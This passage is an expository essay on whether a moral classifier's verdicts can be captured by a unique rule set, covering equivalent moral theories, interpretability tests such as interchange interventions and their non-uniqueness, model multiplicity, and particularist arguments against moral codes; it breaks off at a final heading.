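Dreier could reply that the explanation can be rewritten too, by counting disrespect for a person as part of the bad outcome. He maintains that it matters which features contribute to the verdict, but not whether anyone labels them "good". Baumann responds that this reply assumes that only verdicts matter, and that most philosophers find this assumption less plausible than the equivalence it is supposed to support. Baumann acknowledges that this objection puts the burden of proof on Dreier but doesn't refute him.

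Dreier's view seems right about the two egoists, and about a rule set with an added line that changes no verdict. It is much less convincing about the tattooist. Someone who thinks the customer's consent mattered and someone who thinks it was irrelevant disagree about morality, even if both condemn the tattooist.

### Rival explanations of the same verdicts

Dietrich and List, as well as Baumann, think that theories can be genuine rivals even if they give the same verdict in every case. They compare this to Quine's claim that different scientific theories can fit all the same observations.

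One objection to treating moral theories this way is that equivalent ones agree in every possible world. If, necessarily, an act treats people as ends exactly when its outcome ranks highest, the two descriptions may pick out the same property. Baumann answers that explanation has a direction, which necessary agreement lacks. The Kantian holds that an act is right because it treats people as ends, and the consequentialist holds that it is right because of its outcome. These claims differ even if the two features always occur together.

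A more damaging objection is that the counterpart theories are parasitic, because philosophers build them by copying another theory's verdicts and attaching an explanation afterwards. Baumann takes the worry seriously but replies that it concerns how plausible the copy is, not whether the two explanations conflict. He even thinks that deontologizing strengthens the case for real conflict, because it sets the usual utilitarian explanation against a standard Kantian one without stretching the meaning of "outcome". This reply succeeds, but the recipes show only that a theory has a rival, which may not be worth believing.

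A tie between independently developed theories would be better evidence. Derek Parfit claimed to have found one in *On What Matters* (2011), where he argued that the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism agree about which acts are wrong. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann, 2018) discusses this convergence. Many philosophers do not accept that the three traditions converge.

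### Whether anything could settle the choice

Evidence other than verdicts about cases can help decide between rival moral theories, even when they give the same verdict in every case. This is a reason to reject the still stronger position that nothing could ever decide between such theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two theories on which all and only the acts that maximise pleasure over pain are permissible. A utilitarian consequentialist explains this by the acts' outcomes, and a theological utilitarian by God's will. No moral case could separate the two theories, but a good argument against the existence of God would count heavily against the theological one.

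Philosophers also judge theories by how well they connect separate verdicts, and Kagan's shopping list does badly by this standard. Many consequentializers appeal to intuition as well. They prefer the consequentialist counterpart because they find it compelling that an agent should never have to choose an outcome that ranks below another.

Such considerations may persuade only people who already share them. Schroeder distinguishes three arguments for consequentializing, two of them incompatible with each other, and concludes that none is a serious threat to a committed non-consequentialist. But even a lasting disagreement might be resolvable. The strong position is plausible only for theories that are also equally simple and coherent and fit equally well with everything else we believe, and the recipes for constructing equivalent theories do not guarantee this.

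### Equivalent rules and the four claims

None of these positions affects the claims that a rule set summarizes or predicts a classifier's verdicts. If Rule B matches every verdict, so do the ordered list and the scoring system. The analyst may report whichever is easiest to read, but the wording is then the analyst's choice rather than a finding about the classifier.

The claim of correctness, that acts are wrong when and only when Rule B classifies them as wrong, is also true of all three versions or of none. The positions differ over the stronger claim that acts are wrong for the reasons stated in a particular version. If the versions are notational variants, they share that claim too. If they are rivals, at most one of two conflicting explanations is right, and a moral argument is needed to show which. If nothing could settle the choice, nobody could be justified in preferring either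 explanation.

The claim that a network uses a particular rule is different, because it concerns causes inside the network. Dreier's argument relies on what it means to call an outcome good, and gives no reason to think that two networks with the same verdicts work in the same way. One network might ignore consent once it has detected deception, while another adds up all three features. Rewording "deception, or harm without consent" as "harm without consent, or deception" describes no such difference, so it leaves the analyst nothing more to find out. As with Quine's and Evans's equivalent grammars, a claim about which rule is used needs some observable difference besides the verdicts. The tattooist's case could provide one. Removing the customer's consent should change the internal total in a network that adds up features, even though the verdict stays "wrong", but it should change nothing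 after the detection of deception in a network that stops there.

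## Looking inside the network for the rules it uses

An analyst who can read and change a network's internal states might find out which of several equivalent rule sets it follows. Evans could only imagine injuries to a speaker's nervous system, but researchers can delete or replace any number inside a network and run it again. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer networks in this way. They look for an algorithm, which specifies both the verdict and the steps that lead to it from the features of a case.

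### Two ways to search

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, sort the field's methods into two strategies. The "where-then-what" strategy starts with the network:

1. Find a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that still gives the network's outputs when the analyst removes everything else.
2. Measure the circuit's error, the share of cases in which its output differs from the whole network's.
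3. Interpret each unit in the circuit, for example by looking at the cases that activate it most.
4. Check that the interpretation is consistent. Reading a step's inputs from the units and then applying the algorithm should give the same result as running the network and then reading the step's output.

The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm:

1. Propose an algorithm with definite intermediate steps.
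2. Choose a group of units for each step, and a mapping that translates the group's activity into the step's possible values.
3. Run the network on two cases and copy the group's activity from the second run into the first.
4. Compare the network's output with the output the algorithm predicts after the same swap.

Such a swap is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the prediction is right:

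IIA = (number of swaps after which the network returns the predicted output) / (number of swaps)

### A swap worked by hand

Suppose the consent classifier's verdicts match Rule B (wrong with deception, or with harm and no consent) on all eight combinations of features. At least two algorithms would produce these verdicts:

- Algorithm 1 first determines whether there is harm without consent. It returns "wrong" if there is, or if there is deception.
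- Algorithm 2 determines whether there is deception or harm, and separately whether there is deception or no consent. It returns "wrong" if both answers are yes.

The analyst finds a unit that is active for an act with harm alone and inactive for an act with consent alone. The unit could be registering "harm without consent", as in Algorithm 1, or "deception or harm", as in Algorithm 2. To tell the two algorithms apart, which no query could do, the analyst copies the unit's activity from the harm-only run into the consent-only run. If the network uses Algorithm 1, the verdict should change to "wrong", even though the act involves consent and no harm. If it uses Algorithm 2, the verdict should stay "permissible", because the act still involves neither deception nor a lack of consent.

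Each run has eight combinations, so there are 64 possible swaps. The table shows how Algorithm 1 would score depending on what the unit represents.

| What the unit carries | Swaps that match Algorithm 1 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without consent | 64 | 100% |
| Nothing that affects the verdict | 52 | 81% |
| Deception or harm | 44 | 69% |

Swapping an irrelevant unit never changes the verdict. Algorithm 1 predicts no change in 52 of the 64 swaps, so the unit still scores 81%. An IIA of 80% may therefore be no evidence that a unit matters, and the analyst should look separately at the 12 swaps where Algorithm 1 predicts a change.

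### The XOR experiment

Méloux and colleagues tested whether either strategy leads to a single explanation. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The classifier that returns "wrong" for breaking a just law and for obeying an unjust one also computes XOR. It could do so by checking whether at least one of "breaks the law" and "the law is unjust" is true and then excluding cases where both are, or by detecting each of the two wrongs separately.

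The network is small enough for an exhaustive search. For the where-then-what strategy, the researchers ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then went through each of these layer by layer and listed the logic gates (simple operations such as "and" and "or") that were consistent with each unit's activity. The circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. This is an undercount, because the search ignored gates that might be spread over several units.

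For the what-then-where strategy, the researchers tested two candidate algorithms on every group of units. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

Some of this variety is only in where the explanations place an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An analyst who wants to know which rules a network uses can ignore differences of location. However, both algorithms passed the test, so it couldn't show which one the network used. The test was also less demanding than a perfect score suggests, because two yes-or-no inputs make only four kinds of case, and therefore 16 kinds of swap for a single intermediate step.

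The researchers repeated the experiment with other logic gates and different numbers of units. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

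Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with three units in each hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the researchers increased the number of gates trained at once to four, but did not change significantly between four and six. They had expected a decrease because a network with more tasks should have fewer units to spare for each one. Real moral classifiers have many distinctions to learn but also far more units, and the experiment does not show which effect would be stronger in them.

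Méloux and colleagues also considered whether imperfect training explained the multiple interpretations. Adding noise to the training inputs did not significantly change the number of mappings. It reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

### Replies to non-uniqueness

One of the three responses Méloux and colleagues discuss is to judge explanations by their usefulness. Several explanations can then be good if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute over interventions that may activate a dormant pathway, which plays no part in the network's normal operation. Makelov and colleagues warned that the resulting explanation could misrepresent the mechanism, and Wu and colleagues replied in part that it would still allow prediction and control. That reply is enough for someone who wants to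 change how a classifier treats consent, but it does not support the claim that the classifier uses Rule B, since a useful explanation could describe a dormant pathway.

Another response is to make the causal criteria stricter. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit in a circuit is a good reason to reject a different algorithm. They look instead to causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA, which requires an explanation to account for all the network's states. An analyst who leaves out units would have to show that those units make no causal difference.

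The remaining suggestion is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, as neuroscientists do. For example, an explanation would be more credible if it also held when the inputs were changed. Méloux and colleagues did not test whether this requirement or the stricter criteria would leave only one explanation. They acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions.

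### Evidence from larger networks

The XOR networks have a handful of units, while language models have billions of weights. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in models that large, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, so the whole network has either none or at least that many.

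More recent studies have found many circuits in language models too, though these may not implement different algorithms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "A B C D", some other text and then "A B C", the model should answer "D". The researchers varied only how common the words or word fragments were.

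The circuits contained different connections but were largely interchangeable. Connections found with rare tokens also helped with common tokens, and a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Counting circuits may therefore greatly overstate the number of rules.

This finding would mean little if the method could not detect real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues checked it on small networks that they had trained to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. The method detected the difference in six networks where directly damaging components had confirmed that the two rules relied on different ones.

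But circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits did not perform the same function. An analyst with several circuits therefore has to test each one on the others' cases before concluding how many rules there are.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined small groups of neurons in language models. In the main experiment, three models answered two-step questions. To reach the answer "Scar", for example, the model must first identify the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied their activity from a run on the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activity of 12 random neurons never did.

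Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident but only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. The pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. If it also holds for moral classifiers, internal explanations will be least unique on contested cases.

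Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how disabling neurons can give a wrong idea of what they encode. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from questions about other cities made almost no difference. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed whatever the question was, rather than information about the city.

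An analyst who looks for a classifier's "consent units" by switching units off could make the same mistake. Switching units off might change verdicts even if their activity was the same for every act. Swapping the units' activity between acts with and without consent avoids this problem.

### Mappings that can match any algorithm

Researchers seldom find a concept in a single unit, so they often use an alignment map. This is a reversible function that converts a whole layer's activity into new coordinates, some of which should correspond to a step in the algorithm. They swap those coordinates between two runs and convert the result back into ordinary activity. A standard method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions. The map is usually linear, such as a rotation, but the theory of causal abstraction does not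 require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, some map gives a perfect IIA for any algorithm and any network that perform the same task. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite pieces of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
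- Each layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions explain how the map can succeed. Because a layer's activity identifies the input, a sufficiently powerful map can compute what the algorithm would return after a swap, then select a state that makes the network return the same output. The map itself performs the algorithm's computation, however the network normally works. If the consent classifier met the assumptions, Algorithms 1 and 2 would both match it perfectly, so the test could not distinguish between them.

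Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice. One task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm had an intermediate step that recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

In another experiment, one of three algorithms stayed at an IIA of about 50%, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough. When the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. Testing a map on new cases is therefore a useful safeguard, although some of the suspect maps did well on unseen examples with familiar names.

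Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the trivial result, but it assumes that the network stores each concept linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can mislead researchers by connecting causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the step they were looking for. In one test, the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A map could likewise make an unrelated feature of an act look like consent.

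An analyst can guard against these errors by repeating the search on networks where the right answer is known. If the search finds "harm without consent" in an untrained copy of the classifier, finding it in the trained one is not evidence that the classifier learned it. The analyst can also build two small networks, one that follows Algorithm 1 and one that follows Algorithm 2, and check that the method can distinguish them.

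### A transformer trained on the Moral Machine

Studies of moral judgment inside networks have not yet applied tests this strict. Many look for information about a moral feature in a network's activity, but finding it does not show that the network uses it. If the input mentions consent, a classifier's first layer will probably contain information about consent, even if the verdict never depends on it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information.

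Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters on Moral Machine dilemmas. Its input gives the number of each of 23 character types on each side of the dilemma. It predicts 77% of people's decisions in held-out dilemmas, about as many as the earlier feedforward network.

Goel and colleagues first measured how each character type affects the transformer's choices in 20,000 artificial dilemmas. A pregnant woman on one side made the transformer 12 percentage points more likely to favour that side, and a criminal made it 10 points less likely. These effects describe how the transformer's output depends on its inputs, and many algorithms could produce them.

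The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that determine how much each part of the input influences the others. They scored each head by how much its attention varied and how strongly this correlated with a bias in the transformer's choices. Bias against criminals was associated almost entirely with the first layer, and bias in favour of humans over animals mainly with the second.

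The earlier Moral Machine work did not establish whether a network has one signal for all dilemmas between humans and animals or a separate adjustment for each pairing, because a correlation with the second layer is compatible with both. Goel and colleagues could have investigated this by swapping activity between dilemmas with different animals, but did not.

Their most direct causal test concerned a weighted sum. They estimated a weight for each character from the transformer's own choices, added up the weights on each side of each real dilemma, and labelled the dilemma by the side with the higher total. They then searched the second layer for units whose activity reflected the label. Forty-five of the 256 units were enough to recover the label with 95% accuracy.

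| Measure | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common label | 77.7% |
| Transformer intact | 92.1% |
| Transformer without the 45 units | 90.8% |

Removing the units reduced the transformer's 14.4-point lead over the simplest guess by about 1.2 points, or roughly 8%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

The weighted sum matches the transformer's choice on 92.1% of dilemmas, so the rule is a good summary but fails on the other 7.9%. The evidence that the transformer uses the rule is much weaker. Units that encoded only the transformer's eventual choice would match the labels about 92% of the time, not far below 95%. Removing the units also left most of the transformer's agreement with the weighted sum intact, so other parts must be able to produce the same choices.

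Goel and colleagues showed that the units contain information related to the total and have a small effect on the choice, but not that the transformer decides by adding. They did not test a rival algorithm, such as one that puts humans before animals and adds up weights only to break ties.

### Rules and consequences in three language models

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for the difference between two kinds of moral question. One kind was whether an action was acceptable given a stated rule, and the other was whether it was acceptable given its effects. Shi balanced both kinds across acceptable and unacceptable actions.

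In each model, Shi found two directions, or patterns of activity across a layer. One tracked whether a question mentioned a rule or consequences, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.98, and the other tracked whether the action was acceptable. A question's position along the first direction had almost no correlation with acceptability, so Shi could reject the simpler account that the models had a single scale of moral strictness.

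The first direction also had causal effects. In one model, adding a multiple of it to the activity changed how strongly the model favoured "acceptable" more than twice as much as adding random directions did. But removing either direction had almost no selective effect on the judgments. Adding a direction can change a model's verdict even if the model does not normally depend on that direction, so this experiment does not show which process produces the model's ordinary verdicts.

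The direction may largely reflect wording. On 32 new questions that didn't use the original templates, a classifier based on the model's activity identified the kind of question correctly 19 times, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. A simple keyword detector was correct 24 times. The classifier also did no better than guessing on a set of questions where both kinds began with the same phrase.

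Shi also gave the model questions that favoured neither kind of reasoning. Position along the direction did not detectably correlate with whether the model then reasoned from rules or from consequences. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to the style of moral reasoning in a question.

This information has some causal influence, but it is about the question. A model can represent that a question mentions a rule without applying the rule. Shi compared the two directions with keyword detectors and the single scale of strictness, but did not propose or compare algorithms that compute a verdict from an action's features.

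### An audit of a Llama model

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) observed one language model without intervening in it. They gave it 54 moral prompts and used a tool called Transluce to list prominent neurons, each with an automatically generated description of what it responds to. They then counted the neurons whose descriptions concerned ethics.

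In every group of prompts, about 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The most active of these typically ranked third in activity among all the listed neurons in trolley problems and ninth in other prompts. Some of the most active neurons had descriptions related to details of the setting, such as levers.

Dasdan and colleagues point out that ethics could have a large influence on the answers even if ethics neurons make up a small share. The model could represent harm through many neurons whose descriptions never mention ethics. A very active neuron may also have no effect on the verdict, so a high rank does not show influence.

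The model's recommendations reveal more about its rules than the neuron counts do. All 31 trolley prompts involved a choice between five lives and one. The model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11. A rule of always saving the greater number matches only 19 responses, or 61%. The researchers kept one response per prompt, so some of the variation may be random.

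Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary determines which features dominate, and that the model then answers within that frame. They list other explanations that fit their observations, including simple word overlap, sensible adaptation to the subject, counting lives and learned caution. They did not test these explanations against one another, and without interventions they could not show that the model used any rule. To find out whether mentioning levers affects the verdict, someone would have to swap the activity of the lever-related neurons between two versions of the dilemma and see whether the recommendation changes.

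## Whether choosing one rule set is arbitrary, and what that means for codifying ethics

Queries and interventions eliminate many rival rule sets, but several may survive, and an analyst who then publishes just one has made a choice. A critic who calls that choice arbitrary could mean any of three things:

- Unsettled: the evidence does not determine which rule set to choose.
- Unreasoned: the analyst has no reason for choosing this one.
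- Inconsequential: nothing depends on which one the analyst chooses.

The choice of a rule set can be arbitrary in one sense but not in another, as the consent example shows. Under Rule A, an act is wrong if it is done without consent. Under Rule B, an act is wrong if it involves deception, or if it causes harm and is done without consent.

| Choice | Unsettled | Unreasoned | Inconsequential |
|---|---|---|---|
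| Rule A or B, after 100 cases: the analyst keeps whichever the software returns | yes | yes | no |
| Rule A or B, after 100 cases: the analyst picks B because it permits the solitary walk | yes | no | no |
| Rule B as an ordered list or as a scoring system: the analyst picks the list because it is easier to read | yes | no | yes, for the verdicts |
| Rule A or B, after the classifier's answers to all eight combinations have matched B: the analyst ignores them and tosses a coin | no | yes | no |

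In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use "arbitrary" in roughly the second sense. They call a selection arbitrary if nobody considered it, perhaps because nobody knew there was a choice, and random if someone deliberately left it to chance. By this standard, an analyst who runs an extraction algorithm once and publishes the tree it returns has chosen arbitrarily, but one who lists the rival trees and draws lots has not.

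Extra requirements give the analyst reasons to choose one rule set over another, but several may still qualify. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites Ganesh's finding that adding specifications during model selection does not remove the multiplicity of deep learning models, and a proof by Paes and colleagues that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite. Rule extraction can avoid the multiplicity that comes from finite data when there are few enough features for the analyst to query the classifier on every combination.

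### Simplicity depends on the vocabulary

Analysts most often justify their choice by simplicity. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, Rule A scores 0.02 and Rule B 0.04, so an analyst would choose Rule A for its lower score. But the number of leaves depends on which features the analyst starts with. Suppose one feature is "violation", which is present whenever there is deception or harm without consent, and consent itself is split into three features: the person agreed, was old enough to decide, and was under no pressure. Rule B now needs one question and two leaves, while Rule A needs three questions and four leaves. Rule B therefore scores 0.02 and Rule A 0.04, although both rules give the same verdicts as before.

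One could object that "violation" is a feature contrived to help Rule B. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to make this objection precise. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two conflict about emeralds nobody examines before then. "Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green".

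Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" terms, which people have long used in successful predictions. "Consent" is entrenched in law, medicine and everyday speech, unlike "violation" in the analyst's special sense. This entrenchment is a good reason to write rules for human readers in terms of consent, but it is weaker evidence about a network, whose internal features need not correspond to familiar words. Crowdworkers who think in terms of consent may have influenced what the network learned, but the analyst would have to check this by experiment.

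### Considered judgments

Moral philosophers often test a principle against judgments that people hold confidently after reflection, and revise whichever seems less secure. John Rawls called the point at which principles and judgments agree reflective equilibrium. Rule A does badly on this test because it classifies a solitary walk as wrong, and few people would give up their judgment that the walk is acceptable to keep the rule.

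This is a strong reason to prefer Rule B as a moral code, but it may mislead someone who wants to describe the classifier, since the classifier might share Rule A's mistake. Delphi classified putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad as wrong. An analyst who threw out every rule set that gave this verdict would have made Delphi look more sensible than it was. Readers would also mistake some of the analyst's own moral opinions for discoveries about the network.

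### Caution where the rivals disagree

An analyst can avoid choosing one rule set by reporting a verdict only where all the rival rule sets agree. In the consent example, the eight functions that match all 100 cases agree on the five sampled combinations, and the analyst would mark the other three as unsettled. A wider tolerance leaves fewer verdicts to report, because it admits functions that disagree on some of the sampled combinations too. If the class of rules allows arbitrary exceptions, the analyst might have nothing to report.

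Sometimes a person needs a verdict on a disputed case anyway. Forbidding an act whenever any rival forbids it may sound cautious, but it would forbid the solitary walk. Permitting an act whenever any rival permits it would allow harmful deception of someone who had consented. To decide between these policies, let p be the probability that the act is wrong, a the cost of permitting a wrong act and b the cost of forbidding a permissible one. Forbidding has the lower expected cost if

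p × a > (1 − p) × b.

Four of the eight functions make the walk wrong. If the analyst gives each function equal weight, p is 1/2, and the answer depends only on which mistake is worse. But the exhaustive search for trees found seven that match all 100 cases, and four of them make the walk wrong. If the analyst weights each tree equally instead, p is 4/7, and forbidding the walk is the better choice whenever a is more than three quarters of b. The value of p rises only because the search found more trees that make the walk wrong than trees that don't, partly because two different trees can express the same function.

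### Whether many good models are welcome

Rudin regards a large Rashomon set as an opportunity, since it probably contains a model that people can read. Black and colleagues extend the argument to other qualities. If many models are equally accurate, a lender may be able to find one that ignores applicants' postcodes, or that relies on things applicants can change. They argue that American lenders may therefore be liable for a racial disparity if an equally accurate model would have produced a smaller disparity. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) propose that a company defending a model with discriminatory effects should have to show that it made a reasonable search for a better alternative before using it.

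The same freedom is troubling for the people a model judges. An applicant refused a loan can ask why the lender did not use an equally accurate model that would have approved it, and the lender cannot justify the choice by accuracy. Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between three credit bureaus. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale took this as a sign of arbitrary assessment, but if the bureaus had similar information and aims, the differences could simply result from their using different, equally accurate models.

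Black, Raghavan and Barocas also discuss a contrary view, held by Creel and Hellman, that arbitrariness is a problem only when one algorithm shuts a person out of opportunities everywhere. On this view, a lender that picks a poor model may earn less than it could, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue profit efficiently, and applicants can try another lender. But if every lender uses the same model, the same people are refused each time, so it helps to have many good models for different lenders to adopt. Black and colleagues reply that American credit laws seem designed to prevent arbitrary decisions by private lenders even when applicants have alternatives.

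How much of this applies to extracted rules depends on their use. If a rule set replaces the classifier, the analyst's choice changes the verdict for people in disputed cases, and they have the same complaint as the loan applicant. If the rule set only describes the classifier, the choice affects the explanation they receive, which can also matter. Black and colleagues mention an experiment in which two credit-scoring models made exactly the same predictions, but one model's predictions were explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. An analyst who wanted a classifier to look respectable could publish whichever competing rule set used the most respectable features.

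Black and colleagues recommend that developers write down their criteria, with reasons, and consider only the models that meet them. For loans, the criteria might be an accuracy above 95%, the use of recent banking activity alone, and nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. Several models may still qualify, and the developers can then combine them or choose among them in one of three ways:

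- A majority vote of the models suits a government body, which has a special duty to be consistent.
- A fresh random model for each decision suits frequent choices with low stakes, such as which advertisement to show.
- A single random model, used for every decision, suits private employers and lenders, because it makes them less likely to reject the same people.

These methods can make the treatment of people easier to justify, but they do not make a description of a network more accurate. In the consent example, four of the seven trees return "wrong" and three return "permissible" on each of the three missing combinations. A majority vote of the trees would therefore label the solitary walk and both kinds of deception with consent "wrong". A majority vote of the eight functions would tie on all three, and neither result is evidence about what the classifier would do.

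### McDowell's case against a moral code

The difficulty of settling on one rule set might suggest that there is no moral code to find. McDowell (1979) gives the best-known argument for that conclusion in *Virtue and Reason*, and it does not depend on rival rules. He begins with a kind person, who reliably notices what kindness requires and acts accordingly. If this ability is a form of knowledge, we would naturally expect that someone could state it as a general principle. The kind person would then know this principle and apply it to the facts of the situation to deduce what to do.

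McDowell thinks it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook can be written out as a code. He follows Aristotle in holding that even the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. However carefully people codified their views, they would eventually meet a case where applying the code mechanically seemed wrong to them, even if they had not changed their minds.

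One of McDowell's examples is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. A concern for friends, together with the friend's trouble, explains the action. But other concerns might have applied as well, so a full explanation must also say why this one prevailed. A ranking of concerns would explain that, and a priority vote among written principles works in the same way. McDowell denies that anyone could draw up such rankings in advance for every predicament. In his view, the virtuous person sees one fact about the situation as the salient one, and this perception, rather than a ranking, explains why one concern prevails.

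Many people resist this because they assume that consistent judgment requires a principle that someone could state. McDowell challenges this assumption with an example from Wittgenstein. A person told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Every number up to 1000 was correct, so no finite run of correct answers could have shown that the person had a mental mechanism that guaranteed the rest.

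McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that people who are adding 2 will write 1002 after 1000. He argues that this confidence rests on shared human responses, including a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and that imagining a mental mechanism adds no further support. If even arithmetic depends on such responses, moral judgment can depend on them and still be rational, whether or not it can be stated as a formula.

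This answers an objection to uncodifiability but does not show that ethics is uncodifiable, since "add 2" is itself a rule. McDowell's argument that ethics is uncodifiable rests on his prediction that every moral code will meet counterexamples. Wittgenstein's example also suggests that little follows from non-uniqueness. Endless rules, including "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4", agree on the first 500 numbers, but nobody infers that the even numbers follow no rule.

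An analyst can examine a network's mechanism directly, unlike that of the person in the example. McDowell allows that knowledge of a physiological mechanism could be a good scientific reason to expect the person to write 1002. But he adds that we are also confident the person will not write 1002 while feeling that mere habit has taken over. Similarly, evidence that a network will keep returning the same verdicts as Rule B does not show that the network recognises deception as a reason.

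### Dancy's holism

Dancy bases his argument for particularism on holism, the view that a feature's contribution depends on what else is present. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, and a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre, but no reason at all if the remark is offensive. If every feature can vary like this, we can't rely on a principle such as "harm always counts against an act".

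Generalists, who believe that morality depends on principles, reply that the variation may follow rules of its own. Rule B is a small example, since it specifies exactly when harm matters. When there is no deception, harm makes an act wrong if there is no consent and makes no difference if there is. Dancy responds that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on the nature of moral properties. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, for example, it is no accident that pleasure is good only when it is not malicious.

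The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the most defensible version of the view is more cautious, accepting that there may be some moral principles but denying that rational moral thought depends on them. On this version, principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. A rule set with perfect fidelity could not refute it, because it is about how good judges think.

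### Learning moral words from examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They point out that our moral judgments change as we learn more descriptive information. For example, when we hear that someone broke a promise, we judge the act wrong. We then judge it right when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and wrong again if we learn that many more people died as a result.

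People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply the words to acts they have never encountered and understand one another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that a description could capture, so there must be a pattern for learners to pick up, even if nobody has put it into words.

McDowell had described the same kind of learning differently, as refining a sensitivity to similarities against a background of human nature and ways of life that the pupil already shares. The pupil is shown what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, and then copes with new ones. If this ability consisted in knowing a universal formula, the pupil would have had to guess the formula from very little teaching, which McDowell thinks would be even harder to explain.

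Moral classifiers provide some evidence for Jackson, Pettit and Smith's view. Delphi has no human upbringing, but after training it matched the crowdworkers' labels on most new cases. Written descriptions must therefore contain a pattern that a finite mechanism can learn, at least for most everyday judgments. McDowell's defenders could reply that Delphi, as a language model, may have absorbed something of our shared sense of similarity from human writing.

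A learnable pattern may also be far too complicated to count as a code. Both sides generally accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, which seems to guarantee true generalisations from descriptions to verdicts. But they agree that not all of these generalisations are principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, such a generalisation may be a huge list of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail, that explains nothing. For much the same reasons, Delphi's 11 billion parameters would not count as a code, and neither would a table with a verdict for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no marks.

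### One code, many codes or none

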